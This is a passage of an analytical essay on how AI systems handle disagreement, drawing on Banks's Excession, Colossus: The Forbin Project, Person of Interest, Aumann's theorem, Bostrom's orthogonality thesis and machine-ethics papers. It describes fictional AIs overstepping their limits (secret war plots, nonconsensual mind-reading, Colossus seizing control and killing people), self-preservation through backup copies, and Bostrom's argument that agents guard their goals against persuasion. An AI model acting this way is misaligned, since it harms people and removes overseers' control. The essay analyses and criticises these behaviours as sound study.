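Requiring every Mind to consent could also do harm. If the war would do more good than harm, a single doubter could still block it, and the Affront's victims have no vote. A majority rule would keep one Mind from blocking the war, but the plotters didn't try to win a majority. They may have expected to lose, or they may have thought that a public debate would warn the Affront and ruin the trick. In the second case, the plan can work only if most of the people it commits to war can't discuss it.

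### Dissent by private letter

The Gang is itself a small, unelected group that decides for everyone. OpenFiction's *Interesting Times Gang*, an entry in a glossary of the series, calls it a secretive committee and describes its members as highly respected. The plotters hide their plan from most of the Gang, but members who object to the plot can't easily complain about secrecy in general, because the Gang hides its own discussions from the public.

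Most of the argument takes place in messages between distant ships. A Mind that suspects a plot can't tell which of its colleagues are involved, and accusing the wrong one would warn the plotters. So the doubters write privately to the few Minds they trust and look for evidence. One ship, the *Serious Callers Only*, is so afraid of getting caught between the factions that it writes in cryptic verse.

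The *Anticipation of a New Lover's Arrival* criticizes the other Minds more bluntly. It tells them that as soon as something unique appeared, they rushed to possess it, hid it from other species and began to plan wars, like the kings of old fighting over treasure. But no court or arbiter has the authority to order the plotters to stop, so the critics can only persuade other Minds, expose the plotters, or fight.

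### The ship that reads minds

In ordinary times, the Minds keep one another in line mainly through reputation, and citizens face something similar. Jacobs explains that in the Culture, a small robot follows a murderer everywhere to prevent a second murder. People who see the robot also know what the killer did, so the party invitations stop. Banks's characters call this "social death".

The ship *Grey Area* is a Mind that is shunned for reading people's thoughts without consent. It does this with devices that ships carry, which can reach into a brain from a distance. Fetlińska quotes a passage in which thought and memory are practically the only private property that the Culture recognises, and even thinking about reading someone's mind is "the ultimate in bad manners". Part of the objection is that a Mind could read a human brain so easily, and would be exploiting an enormous difference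 in power.

The *Grey Area* believes it has good reasons, because it hunts people who took part in atrocities and escaped justice. In one case it investigates a genocide by entering the dreams of a retired soldier who helped carry it out. It makes him live through the deaths of his victims, one after another, until his hearts fail. According to Fandom's *Grey Area*, the ship has no crew and has turned its interior into a museum of torture instruments.

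The other ships contemptuously call the *Grey Area* *Meatfucker*, and some argue that it should no longer count as part of the Culture. But they don't try to stop it from reading minds, and it continues. They still find it useful, since it breaks off the investigation to carry a human diplomat to another ship. Shunning marks the act as wrong and may deter other Minds that would hate to be shunned, but it has little effect on one that already prefers to work alone and is convinced that it is right.

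The *Grey Area* and the plotters both break one of the Culture's strongest norms to punish cruelty. Everybody knows that the ship does this, to one suspect at a time, but almost nobody knows that the plotters are risking a war. The Minds' enforcement therefore falls hardest on the ship, the less dangerous offender.

### What shunning can't reach

Other Minds can only punish a plot they know about, and by the time they could prove this one, the Affront would have the fleet and the war would have begun. Exposing the plotters then wouldn't bring back the dead or the ships. If the trick worked perfectly, nobody would ever find out, and the plotters might get credit for a quick victory over an aggressor.

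The plotters' motives also make them harder to deter. Suppose a Mind would lose 100 units of whatever it values if it were shunned, and has a one in ten chance of being caught. The expected loss is 10 units, enough to discourage it from cheating for a private gain of 5. But a Mind that wants to spare billions of people from torture may value that at a million units, and would go ahead even if discovery were certain. The plotters break their arrangement with the other Minds for the sake of strangers rather than for their own gain, so threats that work on selfish agents may fail against them.

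The Minds could look for plots by reading one another's thoughts, but the norm against reading minds that makes the *Grey Area* an outcast protects machines as well as people. This respect for private thought is one of the more attractive things about the Culture, but it also lets conspirators hide their plans. The essay *the culture novels as a dystopia* points out that the Minds can't or won't inspect each other before one of them does harm, and that they destroy the rare Mind that goes badly wrong. The essay takes this as a sign that physical strength and monitoring keep the Culture stable.

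Reputations can be false, too. The *Sleeper Service*, an enormous ship, has officially left the Culture and counts as an "Eccentric". It spends its time arranging people in suspended animation into copies of famous paintings. But it has secretly been working for Special Circumstances all along, and it has built 80,000 warships without the ship assigned to follow it noticing.

### How the war ends

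The opponents never persuade the plotters to stop. A loyal warship, the *Killing Time*, sends copies of its mind to other ships for safekeeping and attacks the stolen fleet alone. It takes control of the *Attitude Adjuster*'s mind and makes it conclude that it has done something unforgivable, and the *Attitude Adjuster* kills itself. The plotters' accomplice condemns the plot, but only while an enemy controls its mind, which is closer to how Daneel's robots convert prisoners in their workshops than to persuasion by argument.

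The *Sleeper Service* then races to the Excession and releases its hidden fleet. The Excession sends out a wave of destructive energy, which stops only after the ship transmits a complete copy of its mind into the Excession. The Excession disappears and the brief war ends. The opponents have prevented a larger war. TV Tropes reports that the plotters are "apparently punished" and that the Affront carry on as before, so the suffering that the plotters wanted to end continues.

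The epilogue reveals that the Excession is intelligent and was watching the societies it met to judge whether they were ready to learn about what lies beyond their universe. It decides that they aren't. Neither side asked for its judgement or ever hears it, so it isn't an arbiter. Kara.Reviews' *Review of Excession* blames the lost opportunity on one part of the Culture that couldn't resist playing political games. All the other Minds and every citizen lose the same chance, although they had no say in the plot.

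The reviewer at Kara.Reviews is also struck that the Culture survives. Its warships have fired on each other with few lasting consequences, and the reviewer thinks a human empire would have broken apart. Banks's assumptions make recovery easier, because the Minds have no scarce resources to fight over, can keep copies of themselves and, unlike rival machines built by enemies, still share most of their values.

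It is less clear whether the Culture learns anything. Norman's doctoral thesis, *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, rejects the view that the Culture is an empire and argues that constant self-analysis keeps it from becoming one. The Minds that uncover the plot provide some of that scrutiny, but only in private and after the fleet has gone.

### Minds with human feelings

The Minds may be too human to serve as a model of AI. SelfAwarePatterns finds them as "fallible, petty, and emotional" as biological beings, only on a larger scale. Fetlińska shows that Banks often writes about their fear, pride and regret, and notes that ships sometimes travel close together just to talk, although they have faster ways to communicate.

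Banks explains the resemblance in *Look to Windward*, where AIs keep something of the character of the species that made them. Some civilisations tried to build "perfect" AIs with none of their makers' values, and almost all of these machines promptly abandoned the material universe. This explains why the Culture's Minds have feelings, but real machines needn't follow a rule of Banks's fictional world.

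The objection weakens some parts of the model more than others. An insulting nickname can hurt a Mind only if it cares what other ships think. A machine without feelings could still lose something if others refused to work with it, but only if they could recognise it the next time, which is often impossible with today's AI agents. The danger of unilateral action doesn't depend on feelings, because ten machines without emotions would run the same 65% risk if each could start the war alone.

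## Two rival systems make contact: Colossus and Guardian, the Machine and Samaritan

The Minds of *Excession* come from one society and know each other by reputation. Two other stories begin with machines that have rival makers and have never met. In the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, an American and a Soviet defence computer make contact and merge. In the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), two surveillance systems fight until one is destroyed. All four machines are far more capable than the people around them, so intelligence alone can't explain why one pair merged and the other fought.

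### From the multiplication table to a merger

The film, based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, opens as Charles Forbin switches on Colossus, a computer inside the Rocky Mountains that controls America's nuclear weapons. Forbin has made it impossible to attack, which means nobody can switch it off. Colossus soon reports another system, and the Soviet Union announces a defence computer of its own, Guardian. Colossus asks for a link to Guardian, and the president agrees because he hopes to find out what the Soviet machine can do.

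Colossus starts by sending Guardian the multiplication table. It reaches calculus in less than an hour, then moves on to mathematics that Forbin can't follow. Polster and Ross transcribe the scene in *Colossus*, part of a website about mathematics in films. Guardian replies with the same lesson from the beginning. In *Colossus and the Singularity*, Fehlinger (2001) describes how Colossus slows down until Guardian catches up and the two screens show the same formulas in step. The mathematics then stops, Colossus announces an "intersystem language", and the screens fill with dense text that no human can read.

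Arithmetic is a sensible place to start building a common language, because it is the same in Moscow and Washington and each machine can check that the other has understood by looking at its next line. But a common language doesn't give two machines common aims, and they could use it just as well to threaten each other.

The two governments fear that the computers are trading secrets, so they cut the link. Colossus then fires a missile at a Soviet oil field, and Guardian fires one at an air base in Texas. Both machines are demanding that both governments restore the link, though the exchange looks like a war between the two computers. After the governments restore it, Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the other missile destroys the oil field and a nearby town. Colossus later announces that it has fused with Guardian.

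### A purpose that doesn't mention sides

*Colossus* (2022), a review of the film, says that both computers have the same imperative, peace. *Evil AI @ The Movies* (Pynadath, 2007) notes that Guardian has a decentralised design and Colossus a centralised one, but this doesn't affect how well they get on.

The exact wording of the purpose matters a great deal, though. Both machines succeed if war doesn't break out, so they can work together to prevent it. If the governments had instead told each machine to make sure that its own side won, the two orders would have sounded just as similar, but the machines would have had an instruction conflict, like the hospital systems that each had to secure the only bed. The president seems to have wanted something closer to this. When he learns of Guardian, he complains that this was the one race America was going to win.

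The film never shows what the machines say to each other in their new language, so a viewer can't tell whether they disagreed about anything. Guardian may have had little influence on the outcome. Forbin jokes that Colossus must be sending it back to school, and Fehlinger suggests that Guardian may have been the more primitive machine and needed Colossus to teach it. According to Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, the merged machine calls itself Unity but keeps the Colossus logo. The merger could be an agreement between equals, Guardian's adoption of Colossus's views, or a takeover, and all three would look like agreement from the outside.

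### An argument at a school

In *Person of Interest*, the programmer Harold Finch has built the Machine for the US government. It analyses surveillance data to predict terrorist attacks, and also detects other planned murders, which Finch and a small team try to prevent. Samaritan is a rival system with similar abilities. According to TV Tropes' *Recap* of an earlier episode, another programmer, Arthur Claypool, developed it but left it incomplete. John Greer, a former British spy who has lost faith in nations, helps bring Samaritan online.

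In "The Cold War", first broadcast in December 2014, Samaritan wants to draw the Machine out of hiding. It begins by taking over one of the team's cases, in which a woman is about to kill her abusive husband. Samaritan's operative stops her, then arranges the husband's death by insulin overdose. Next, Samaritan gives New York a day almost without crime. Person of Interest Wiki's *The Cold War* notes that it does this partly by executing guilty people without trial. When the Machine still refuses to talk, Samaritan releases a mass of private information and causes a day of bloodshed in the city.

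The Machine then agrees to a meeting at a school. Root, a hacker on Finch's team, speaks for the Machine, and a young boy named Gabriel speaks for Samaritan.

Samaritan argues that people have fought over their beliefs for thousands of years and will destroy themselves unless something gives them structure. It offers itself as the one thing for them to believe in. Gizmodo's *The Most Terrible Revelation In Last Night's Person Of Interest* reports that Samaritan doesn't want to wipe people out, because both machines need the information people generate and would have no purpose without it. The Machine replies that the world belongs to people and that they should keep their free will. When Samaritan calls itself a god, the Machine answers that it has found little difference between gods and monsters.

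The Machine also says that its maker gave it a moral code, which Samaritan lacks. Samaritan says that it has seen this code waver, and the Machine did once tell Finch's team to kill a congressman. Samaritan adds that the Machine tried to kill it as soon as it became aware. The Machine admits that it can't win, but it intends to fight anyway and to let its human helpers risk their lives, because they share the belief they would be dying for. Samaritan promises to destroy the Machine and starts crashing the stock market.

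The crime-free day is good evidence that Samaritan's control would reduce crime, and its opponents don't dispute this. The disagreement is mostly over whether less crime would justify the control. According to Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest*, Finch finds the peaceful city as unappealing as the chaotic one, because in both a machine judges and sentences everybody.

The conflict lasts another season and a half and is settled by force. Finch releases a computer virus that will destroy both machines. Each has a backup copy, and Samaritan tries to save its own by sending it to a satellite. John Reese, a member of Finch's team, stays on a rooftop to send the Machine's copy after it and dies when a missile hits the building. The Machine's copy destroys Samaritan's, returns to Earth and resumes its work. Neither machine has changed its views, and they never had an arbiter to settle their disagreement.

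### What the two stories assume

Doux Reviews attributes the machines' conflict to what they were taught. Finch taught the Machine to value human life, while Samaritan learned that people are stupid and pliable and that it may use them however it likes. In io9's *Forget Skynet*, Greg Plageman, who ran the series with its creator Jonathan Nolan, says they decided to create one moral AI and one that might not be moral at all.

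According to Gizmodo, Samaritan tells the Machine that Finch could not stop it from evolving, which suggests that even a careful maker may not keep full control of what he makes.

Still, *Person of Interest* mostly assumes that a machine gets its values from how people make it, and that becoming more intelligent doesn't correct those values. *Colossus* assumes much the same. Its machines agree because two hostile governments happened to give them the same purpose. If the Soviets had built Samaritan and the Americans had built the Machine, the two systems would have exchanged their first multiplication tables just as smoothly and still gone to war.

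The stories also differ in how the machines communicate. Colossus and Guardian exchange data directly for hours, in a language made for the purpose. The Machine and Samaritan have one short conversation in English, speaking through two people, and neither can check what the other says. A better connection might have helped the Machine and Samaritan agree about the facts.

### Agreeing to disagree

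Many people expect intelligent machines to agree with each other simply because they are intelligent. Asimov's portrayal of four Machines that never disagree depends on a similar idea. A theorem partly supports this idea for beliefs.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two agents have a common prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the agents have seen quite different evidence. An agent's prior is the probability it gives an event before seeing any evidence, and its posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. Something is common knowledge between two agents if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann's agents are people, but the proof also works for machines.

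Aumann's illustration uses a coin that may be biased. Two agents start by thinking that every degree of bias is equally likely, so both give heads a probability of 1/2. Each then sees one toss in private. The first agent sees heads and raises its probability of heads on the next toss to 2/3. The second sees tails and lowers its probability to 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw. Both now know of one head and one tail, so they return to 1/2.

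Neither agent described its evidence, but the figures were enough because each one summarized what that agent had seen. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson make this point in a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), calling another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

Agreement takes longer when an opinion could have come from several different bodies of evidence. Suppose each agent privately sees four tosses. The first sees three heads and a tail, and the second sees one head and three tails. Their posteriors are again 2/3 and 1/3. But if neither knows how many tosses the other saw, the first can't tell whether "1/3" reflects one toss or four, and it may give more weight to its own evidence. They then have to announce their revised figures and revise again, and Aumann's result implies that this continues until the figures match.

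The theorem fails without the endless chain of "knows that the other knows". Aumann proves this with four equally likely possibilities, which could be a fire in any one of four silos. Only silos 1 and 4 hold missiles, and two machines estimate the probability that a missile is at risk. Machine A's sensor shows whether the fire is in the first two silos or the last two. Machine B's shows only whether it is in silo 4. Each machine knows how the other's sensor works.

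The fire is in silo 1. A knows that it is in silo 1 or 2, so it says 1/2. B knows that it is in silo 1, 2 or 3, so it says 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure without being told, yet they still differ. B then announces 1/3, and A announces that it still says 1/2, as B expected if the fire was in silo 1 or 2. If the fire had been in silo 3, B's announcement would have ruled out silo 4 for A, and A would have dropped to zero. B can therefore rule out silo 3, and it moves to 1/2 as well. The announcements bring them into agreement even though each already knew the other's original figure.

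### Why the theorem doesn't settle moral disputes

The theorem is about probabilities, and two machines can agree on every probability and still reach opposite verdicts. Suppose the Machine and Samaritan both conclude that people have a 30% chance of destroying themselves this century if they stay free, and a 5% chance if Samaritan governs them. Samaritan cares only whether people survive, so it scores survival at 100 with or without freedom. The Machine scores survival in freedom at 100 but survival under control at only 60.

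| | People stay free | Samaritan governs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 70% | 95% |
| Samaritan's expected score | 70 | 95 |
| The Machine's expected score | 70 | 57 |

Like the hospital systems that counted lives and years, the Machine and Samaritan agree on the facts but reach different verdicts. New evidence could bring their verdicts together. For example, if it raised the chance that humanity would destroy itself when left free above 43%, the Machine would prefer control too.

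The machines can also keep disagreeing about facts if they don't have a common prior. Suppose a riot is four times as likely if people would destroy themselves without supervision as if they wouldn't. A machine that gave self-destruction a 50% probability before the riot moves to 80%, while one that started at 10% moves only to 31%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, and telling each other their figures changes nothing. Aumann discusses the economist John Harsanyi's view that rational agents with the same information should assign the same probabilities. Aumann remarks that his own theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do go on disagreeing, though they may suspect each other of bias. The assumption of a common prior seems even weaker for machines. Samaritan's low opinion of people came from its training, and two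 developers may give their systems different priors.

Honesty is the other requirement. Aumann says that posteriors become common knowledge if the agents tell each other their posteriors and "trust each other". If the second agent in the coin example stood to gain from making heads look unlikely, the first agent would learn very little from its report of 1/3. The Machine has good reason to discount what Samaritan says, since Samaritan has just turned a city's residents against one another to get a meeting.

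Trust may not be enough either. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his theorem does not state. Two of these are that the agents have common knowledge of which prior they share, and common knowledge that both update it by the standard rule. Two copies of one program might meet these conditions, provided each could be sure that the other was an unaltered copy.

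### Would values converge too?

A moral realist, who holds that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them, can object that the table above treats values as mere settings. If there is a fact about how much freedom is worth, then the Machine's 60 and Samaritan's 100 are both estimates of it, and at least one is wrong. Each machine's verdict would be evidence for the other machine, as each coin toss was, and with enough intelligence and honest discussion their values would converge as their beliefs do.

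This is a serious reply, but realism doesn't remove the theorem's conditions. The machines would still need common priors about morality, and it isn't clear what evidence would correspond to the tosses. If the evidence is moral intuition, a machine's intuitions come from its training, and Samaritan's would favour Samaritan. Many people still find the reply's conclusion natural. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) notes that we like to think wisdom and benevolence come with intelligence.

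Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. He takes intelligence to be skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and this skill doesn't determine the ends themselves. A highly intelligent machine therefore need not have good values, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a beach.

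Bostrom finds some support in David Hume, who thought that a belief about what is good can't move anyone to act without a desire. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would be moved to act on them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays. Samaritan might likewise fail to understand some moral truth and be no worse at winning wars.

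Machines may also have a reason to avoid being persuaded. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so Bostrom expects intelligent agents to protect their final goals from change. Values seem to differ most from beliefs in this respect. The agents in Aumann's example welcome each other's figures because a more accurate belief about the coin helps them whatever their goals are. If the Machine could foresee that an hour with Samaritan would leave it content with Samaritan's rule, it should, by its present values, stay away from the school.

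Bostrom allows exceptions. An agent that misses out on good deals because nobody trusts it could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify the change. Two rival machines might also merge into one with a compromise goal, if each expected to gain more by sharing control of the world equally than by fighting. In that case, a merger like the one in *Colossus* wouldn't show that the machines' values had converged.

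The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. Developers who train their systems on much the same human writing may well produce machines with similar values, and experiments on language models measure how often they reach a consensus. Such agreement would come from similar origins, as it did for Colossus and Guardian. The thesis doesn't refute moral realism either, since a realist can accept that Samaritan is possible and say that it is mistaken. But if Bostrom is right, the realist can't count on Samaritan to notice its mistake. That would require moral facts to exist, and intelligence to make a machine both see them and care about them.

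### Two machines against everyone else

Convergence between AI systems might not be good for people. Colossus and Guardian settle whatever differences they had and establish a dictatorship. They have Soviet agents kill Guardian's designer, and they keep Forbin under constant watch. When the two governments secretly begin to disarm the missiles, the merged machine detonates two of them, killing thousands. It then orders half a million people off Crete to make room for a bigger computer.

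Colossus, like Samaritan, has an argument for its rule. It says that its purpose was to prevent war, that it has done so, and that people are better off under its rule than under one another's. Sci-fi Interfaces supports this argument with numbers. War has killed between 150 million and a billion people throughout history, so a machine that reasons numerically could consider ending it well worth a million deaths. Fehlinger also considers the machine's intentions benevolent and observes that each of its violent acts responds to a human provocation.

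The provocations, however, are mostly attempts to regain control of the missiles. Sci-fi Interfaces also gives two reasons for doubt: the Soviets were trying to reconnect Guardian when the missile hit, and the real Cold War ended without any computer taking over. The film also gives no sign that Colossus can question its goal. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* takes the film's message to be that people should keep their autonomy, even if they are idiots and risk a nuclear war. Samaritan would call that message an excuse. The Machine would agree with it, which is why people in *Person of Interest* still have a powerful ally. The economy crashes and several of Finch's friends die as a result, but people keep a say in what happens to them.

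Agreement between machines can also look like better evidence than it is. If a government asks two systems whether a policy is safe and both say yes, that is reassuring only if they could have made different mistakes. Guardian had learned from Colossus, so by the time anyone thought to ask it for a second opinion, it would have repeated Colossus's answer.

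## Machine ethics: agents that judge, argue and vote

The machines in these stories fight, merge or hide partly because they have no procedure for handling disagreement. Researchers in machine ethics have designed several: an agent can judge what other agents do, a program can turn conflicting rules into arguments and work out which ones hold up against the others, or a group of machines can vote.

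### Robin Hood judges Little John

In *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) give an agent one procedure for both choosing its own acts and judging the acts of others, whereas many designs for ethical machines treat other agents as part of the environment. The procedure separates a theory of the good, which labels acts as moral or immoral, from a theory of the right, which picks an act when morals, desires and abilities conflict. For example, stealing may be bad under the theory of the good, but the theory of the right may still allow a starving orphan to take an apple.

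The agent starts with beliefs about its situation and desires. From these it works out which acts are possible and which it wants to perform. It then uses its moral values and rules to identify which acts are moral. For example, giving to a poor agent supports the value of generosity, which a rule may count as moral. Finally, the agent tests the acts against a ranked list of ethical principles to select the "rightful" ones.

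One example comes from an old objection to Kant. A fugitive is hiding in an agent's house, and a killer at the door threatens the agent and demands to know where the fugitive is. The agent has two moral rules, to prevent murders and not to lie, and it also wants to avoid trouble with the killer. It can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. Its top principle is the doctrine of double effect, which can permit an act with a bad side effect if the agent doesn't intend the harm. In the paper's evaluation, telling the truth and refusing both satisfy this principle, but lying doesn't. The next principle rules out any act that breaks a moral rule. Telling the truth would break the rule to prevent murders, so the agent refuses to answer.

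An agent judges another by running the same procedure and checking whether the other's act is in the resulting set. In a "blind" judgment, the judging agent uses only its own beliefs and principles. In a partially informed judgment, it replaces some of these with the other agent's, and in a fully informed one, it replaces them all.

Cointe and colleagues tested the model with a small program about Robin Hood. Robin believes Paul is the only poor agent. He wants to court Marian and steal from the rich, but his moral rule favours generosity to the poor. No available act is both desired and moral, so the program moves to the next principle on its list and selects giving to Paul. Little John gives to Peter instead, and Robin, judging blind, finds this unethical. But Little John believes Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and when Robin judges the act using Little John's beliefs, he finds it ethical.

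Replacing one component at a time can therefore show why two agents disagree. If Robin's verdict changes when he uses Little John's beliefs, they disagree about the facts, like the two hospital systems with different blood test results. If it changes only when he uses Little John's moral rules, they have different values.

### When the other agent has different principles

Suppose that Little John knew Peter was rich and gave him the money anyway, because Little John values loyalty above generosity and Peter is a friend. Replacing Robin's beliefs no longer resolves the disagreement, because the gift is wrong by Robin's principles and right by Little John's. The model can produce both verdicts but provides no way to choose between them. Cointe and colleagues treat every judgment as relative to the beliefs, values and principles used to make it.

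Having both verdicts is still useful because it lets Robin distinguish an agent that follows different principles from one that violates its own, which Asimov's warring robots find hard to do. Robin can also judge an agent by the duties of its role, as people judge a doctor by a medical code, or predict how another agent will judge him. But an agent can follow terrible principles consistently. Samaritan might well be acceptable under a fully informed judgment, so a critic would have to return to its own principles to object.

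Blind judgment has the opposite fault of condemning too much. Robin's set of rightful acts contains only the gift to Paul, so the program would have classed Little John as unethical for doing nothing. The method also has no degrees of wrongness, so a gift to the wrong person gets the same verdict as a murder. Cointe and colleagues hoped to add measures of how far an act is from being right and how similar two agents' ethics are.

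The informed judgments depend on information that the other agent may have reason to falsify. If Little John wanted to enrich a friend, he could claim he had thought Peter was poor. The paper leaves open how agents learn each other's beliefs and principles, and it assumes that they share a vocabulary of moral values.

These faults matter more once agents act on their judgments. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that each agent use such judgments to form an image of how ethically the others behave, and cooperate on that basis. If the judgments were blind, a group could shun an honest agent for acting on better information.

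### Rules that attack each other

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) deals with moral conflict inside a single machine. The advisor is named after Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's conscience. The machine's stakeholders, such as its manufacturer, its users and the legal authorities, supply rules in advance. When a morally sensitive situation comes up, Jiminy turns the rules that apply into arguments about what the machine should do.

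Arguments attack each other when their conclusions conflict. A set of arguments can be accepted if none of its members attack each other and the set attacks every outside argument that attacks it. If several such sets recommend incompatible acts, the machine has a moral dilemma.

The paper's main example is a smart speaker that records a household in Norway and picks up signs of a danger that could cost many lives. The stakeholders have supplied these rules:

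- **The law:** The speaker should comply with the law. A company doing business in Norway must also comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation.
- **The household:** A device that collects data should protect its users' privacy. A device that learns of a grave danger to society should report it.
- **The manufacturer:** If there are signs of grave danger, the speaker should collect data without asking permission. A company registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

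Jiminy has four ways to look for an answer, and it can stop as soon as one of them produces no dilemma.

| Step | What Jiminy considers | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each stakeholder separately | The law: comply with the law. The household: protect privacy. The manufacturer: collect data without permission |
| 2 | All the stakeholders' arguments together | Either collect data and report the danger, or protect privacy |
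| 3 | All the stakeholders' rules together | Either comply with the law and the GDPR and report, or collect data and report, or comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
| 4 | The same rules, plus a ranking of stakeholders | Comply with the law and the GDPR, and report |

In the first step, the household's own rules conflict because reporting the danger would violate its privacy. In the example, privacy counts as a reason against reporting, but not the reverse, so the privacy argument prevails.

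In the second step, the manufacturer's argument for collecting data attacks the privacy argument. This restores the argument for reporting, which only the privacy argument had defeated. The manufacturer's argument also attacks the argument for complying with the law, which cannot attack it in return and so is defeated.

In the third step, Jiminy can build new arguments by combining different stakeholders' rules. The manufacturer's rule establishes that it does business in Norway, and the law's rule then requires it to comply with the GDPR, a conclusion neither stakeholder could reach alone. The new argument attacks the manufacturer's plan to collect data without permission, so the argument for complying with the law could now survive. The number of surviving sets rises from two to three, and the number of pairs of conflicting duties rises from two to five. Pooling the stakeholders' rules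 has made this dilemma worse, whereas Aumann's agents come to agree by pooling what they know.

Pooling can also help. A variation of the example replaces the rule about the GDPR with one that permits the company not to protect privacy under the law. Jiminy treats permissions as exceptions that override duties, so the third step now gives a single answer, which is to comply with the law and report the danger.

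In the original example, only the fourth step resolves the dilemma, when Jiminy applies its own rules about whose view takes priority. The law outranks the manufacturer when a device collects data, and the law also outranks the household when there may be a grave danger. The speaker therefore reports the danger.

Under this answer, the speaker complies with the GDPR, a data protection law, but oddly gives up its duty to protect privacy. This is because the example lists privacy as conflicting with "comply with the law" but not with "comply with the GDPR". An engineer who listed different conflicts could get a different recommendation from the same stakeholders.

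### Who ranks the stakeholders?

Whoever writes the ranking in the fourth step is in effect the arbiter, but Liao and colleagues assume that the ranking already exists. They do stop a stakeholder from gaining priority just by describing the situation in a way that others dispute. For example, a manufacturer couldn't take charge by declaring an emergency if the other stakeholders disagreed that there was one.

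In an earlier version of the system, even an agreed ranking can leave the outcome undecided. In the example from *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018), a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The law requires the home to call the police. The parents want it to tell them instead of the police, and the manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy. The teenager argues that medical use isn't illegal, but this argument fails because the home has observed that the use is recreational. Two sets of arguments remain, one for calling the police and one against.

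The system then compares the values behind each set, using a ranking with legality at the top and health at the bottom. If it compares the sets by their most important value, the police win, because only their set includes legality. If it compares them by their least important value, the result is a tie, because both include health. Even if the family accepted the whole ranking, they would also need to know which comparison the system uses to predict whether the police would come.

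Liao and colleagues reject majority voting because they want the system to consider the stakeholders' reasons. An argument that rests on a false assumption, as the teenager's did, should lose however many people support it. The system can also explain its answer by showing which argument defeated which. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) also presents argumentation as a possible way to make an agent's decisions easier to explain.

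Two separate machines could argue as Jiminy's stakeholders do and might find the exact rule on which they differ. But Jiminy's stakeholders are only sets of rules inside one device, so the losing side can't refuse to cooperate. Samaritan is a separate machine, so it could still crash the stock market after losing every argument.

Computing time is also a problem because each step can greatly increase the number of sets to check. For urgent decisions, such as a self-driving car's, Liao and colleagues suggest using the best answer available at the deadline. Two cars with identical rules might then act differently because one had a faster computer, much like the planners with different horizons in *Bounded Morality*.

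### Three machines vote on a refusal

Voting is simpler, since the machines don't have to give reasons. It is a form of aggregation, which means using a rule to combine several agents' verdicts into one. Suppose three hospital machines have to decide whether to override a patient's refusal of treatment. All three accept that overriding is right if the patient lacks the capacity to decide and the treatment would help, and wrong otherwise.

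| | Does the patient lack capacity? | Would treatment help? | Override the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine B | Yes | No | No |
| Machine C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each machine's votes are consistent, but the majority votes contradict each other. A majority finds that each of the two conditions for overriding the refusal is met, but a majority also finds that overriding it would be wrong. The hospital respects the refusal if it follows the votes in the last column, but treats the patient by force if it draws its conclusion from the votes on the two conditions.

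List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this problem the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. A majority may find that there was a valid contract, and a different majority may find that the defendant's conduct would breach it, while most of the judges think the defendant isn't liable.

With more conditions, the gap can get wider. List and Pettit describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They think they should only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet two of the three accept each condition. If the hospital's rule had three conditions, a vote on the conditions could override a refusal that every machine thought it should respect.

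The hospital machines share a moral rule but disagree about the patient, so giving every machine the same ethics would not prevent the problem. If they also disagreed about the rule, the hospital would have to put that to a vote too.

### Why a better voting rule doesn't help

A natural response is to look for a better rule than majority voting. List and Pettit prove that no rule can solve the problem in every case if it has to meet three conditions:

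- **Universal domain:** The rule works for every possible combination of votes, as long as each voter's own judgments are rational.
- **Anonymity:** It makes no difference which voter cast which set of votes.
- **Systematicity:** The rule treats all propositions alike, so two propositions with the same votes get the same collective verdict.

A set of judgments is rational here if it is complete (it includes each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never includes both) and deductively closed (it includes whatever follows from the propositions in it). The theorem states that no rule can meet the theorem's three conditions and always produce rational collective judgments. It applies to any group of two or more that votes on at least two separate propositions, on whether both are true, and on whether it is false that both are true.

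The hospital example shows why this is so for three voters. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many votes it gets. Three propositions have two votes each: that the patient lacks capacity, that treatment would help, and that these two conditions are not both true. If two votes are enough, the group accepts all three and contradicts itself. If two votes aren't enough, the group rejects "not both true", so to be complete it must accept "both true". It must then accept each condition, but each has only two votes, which we assumed isn't enough.

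The hospital can avoid the contradiction by dropping anonymity and letting one machine, or a doctor, decide, or by dropping systematicity and voting only on the two conditions, which leads to forced treatment. List and Pettit warn that people may disagree about which propositions should count as premises, since one person's premise can be another's conclusion.

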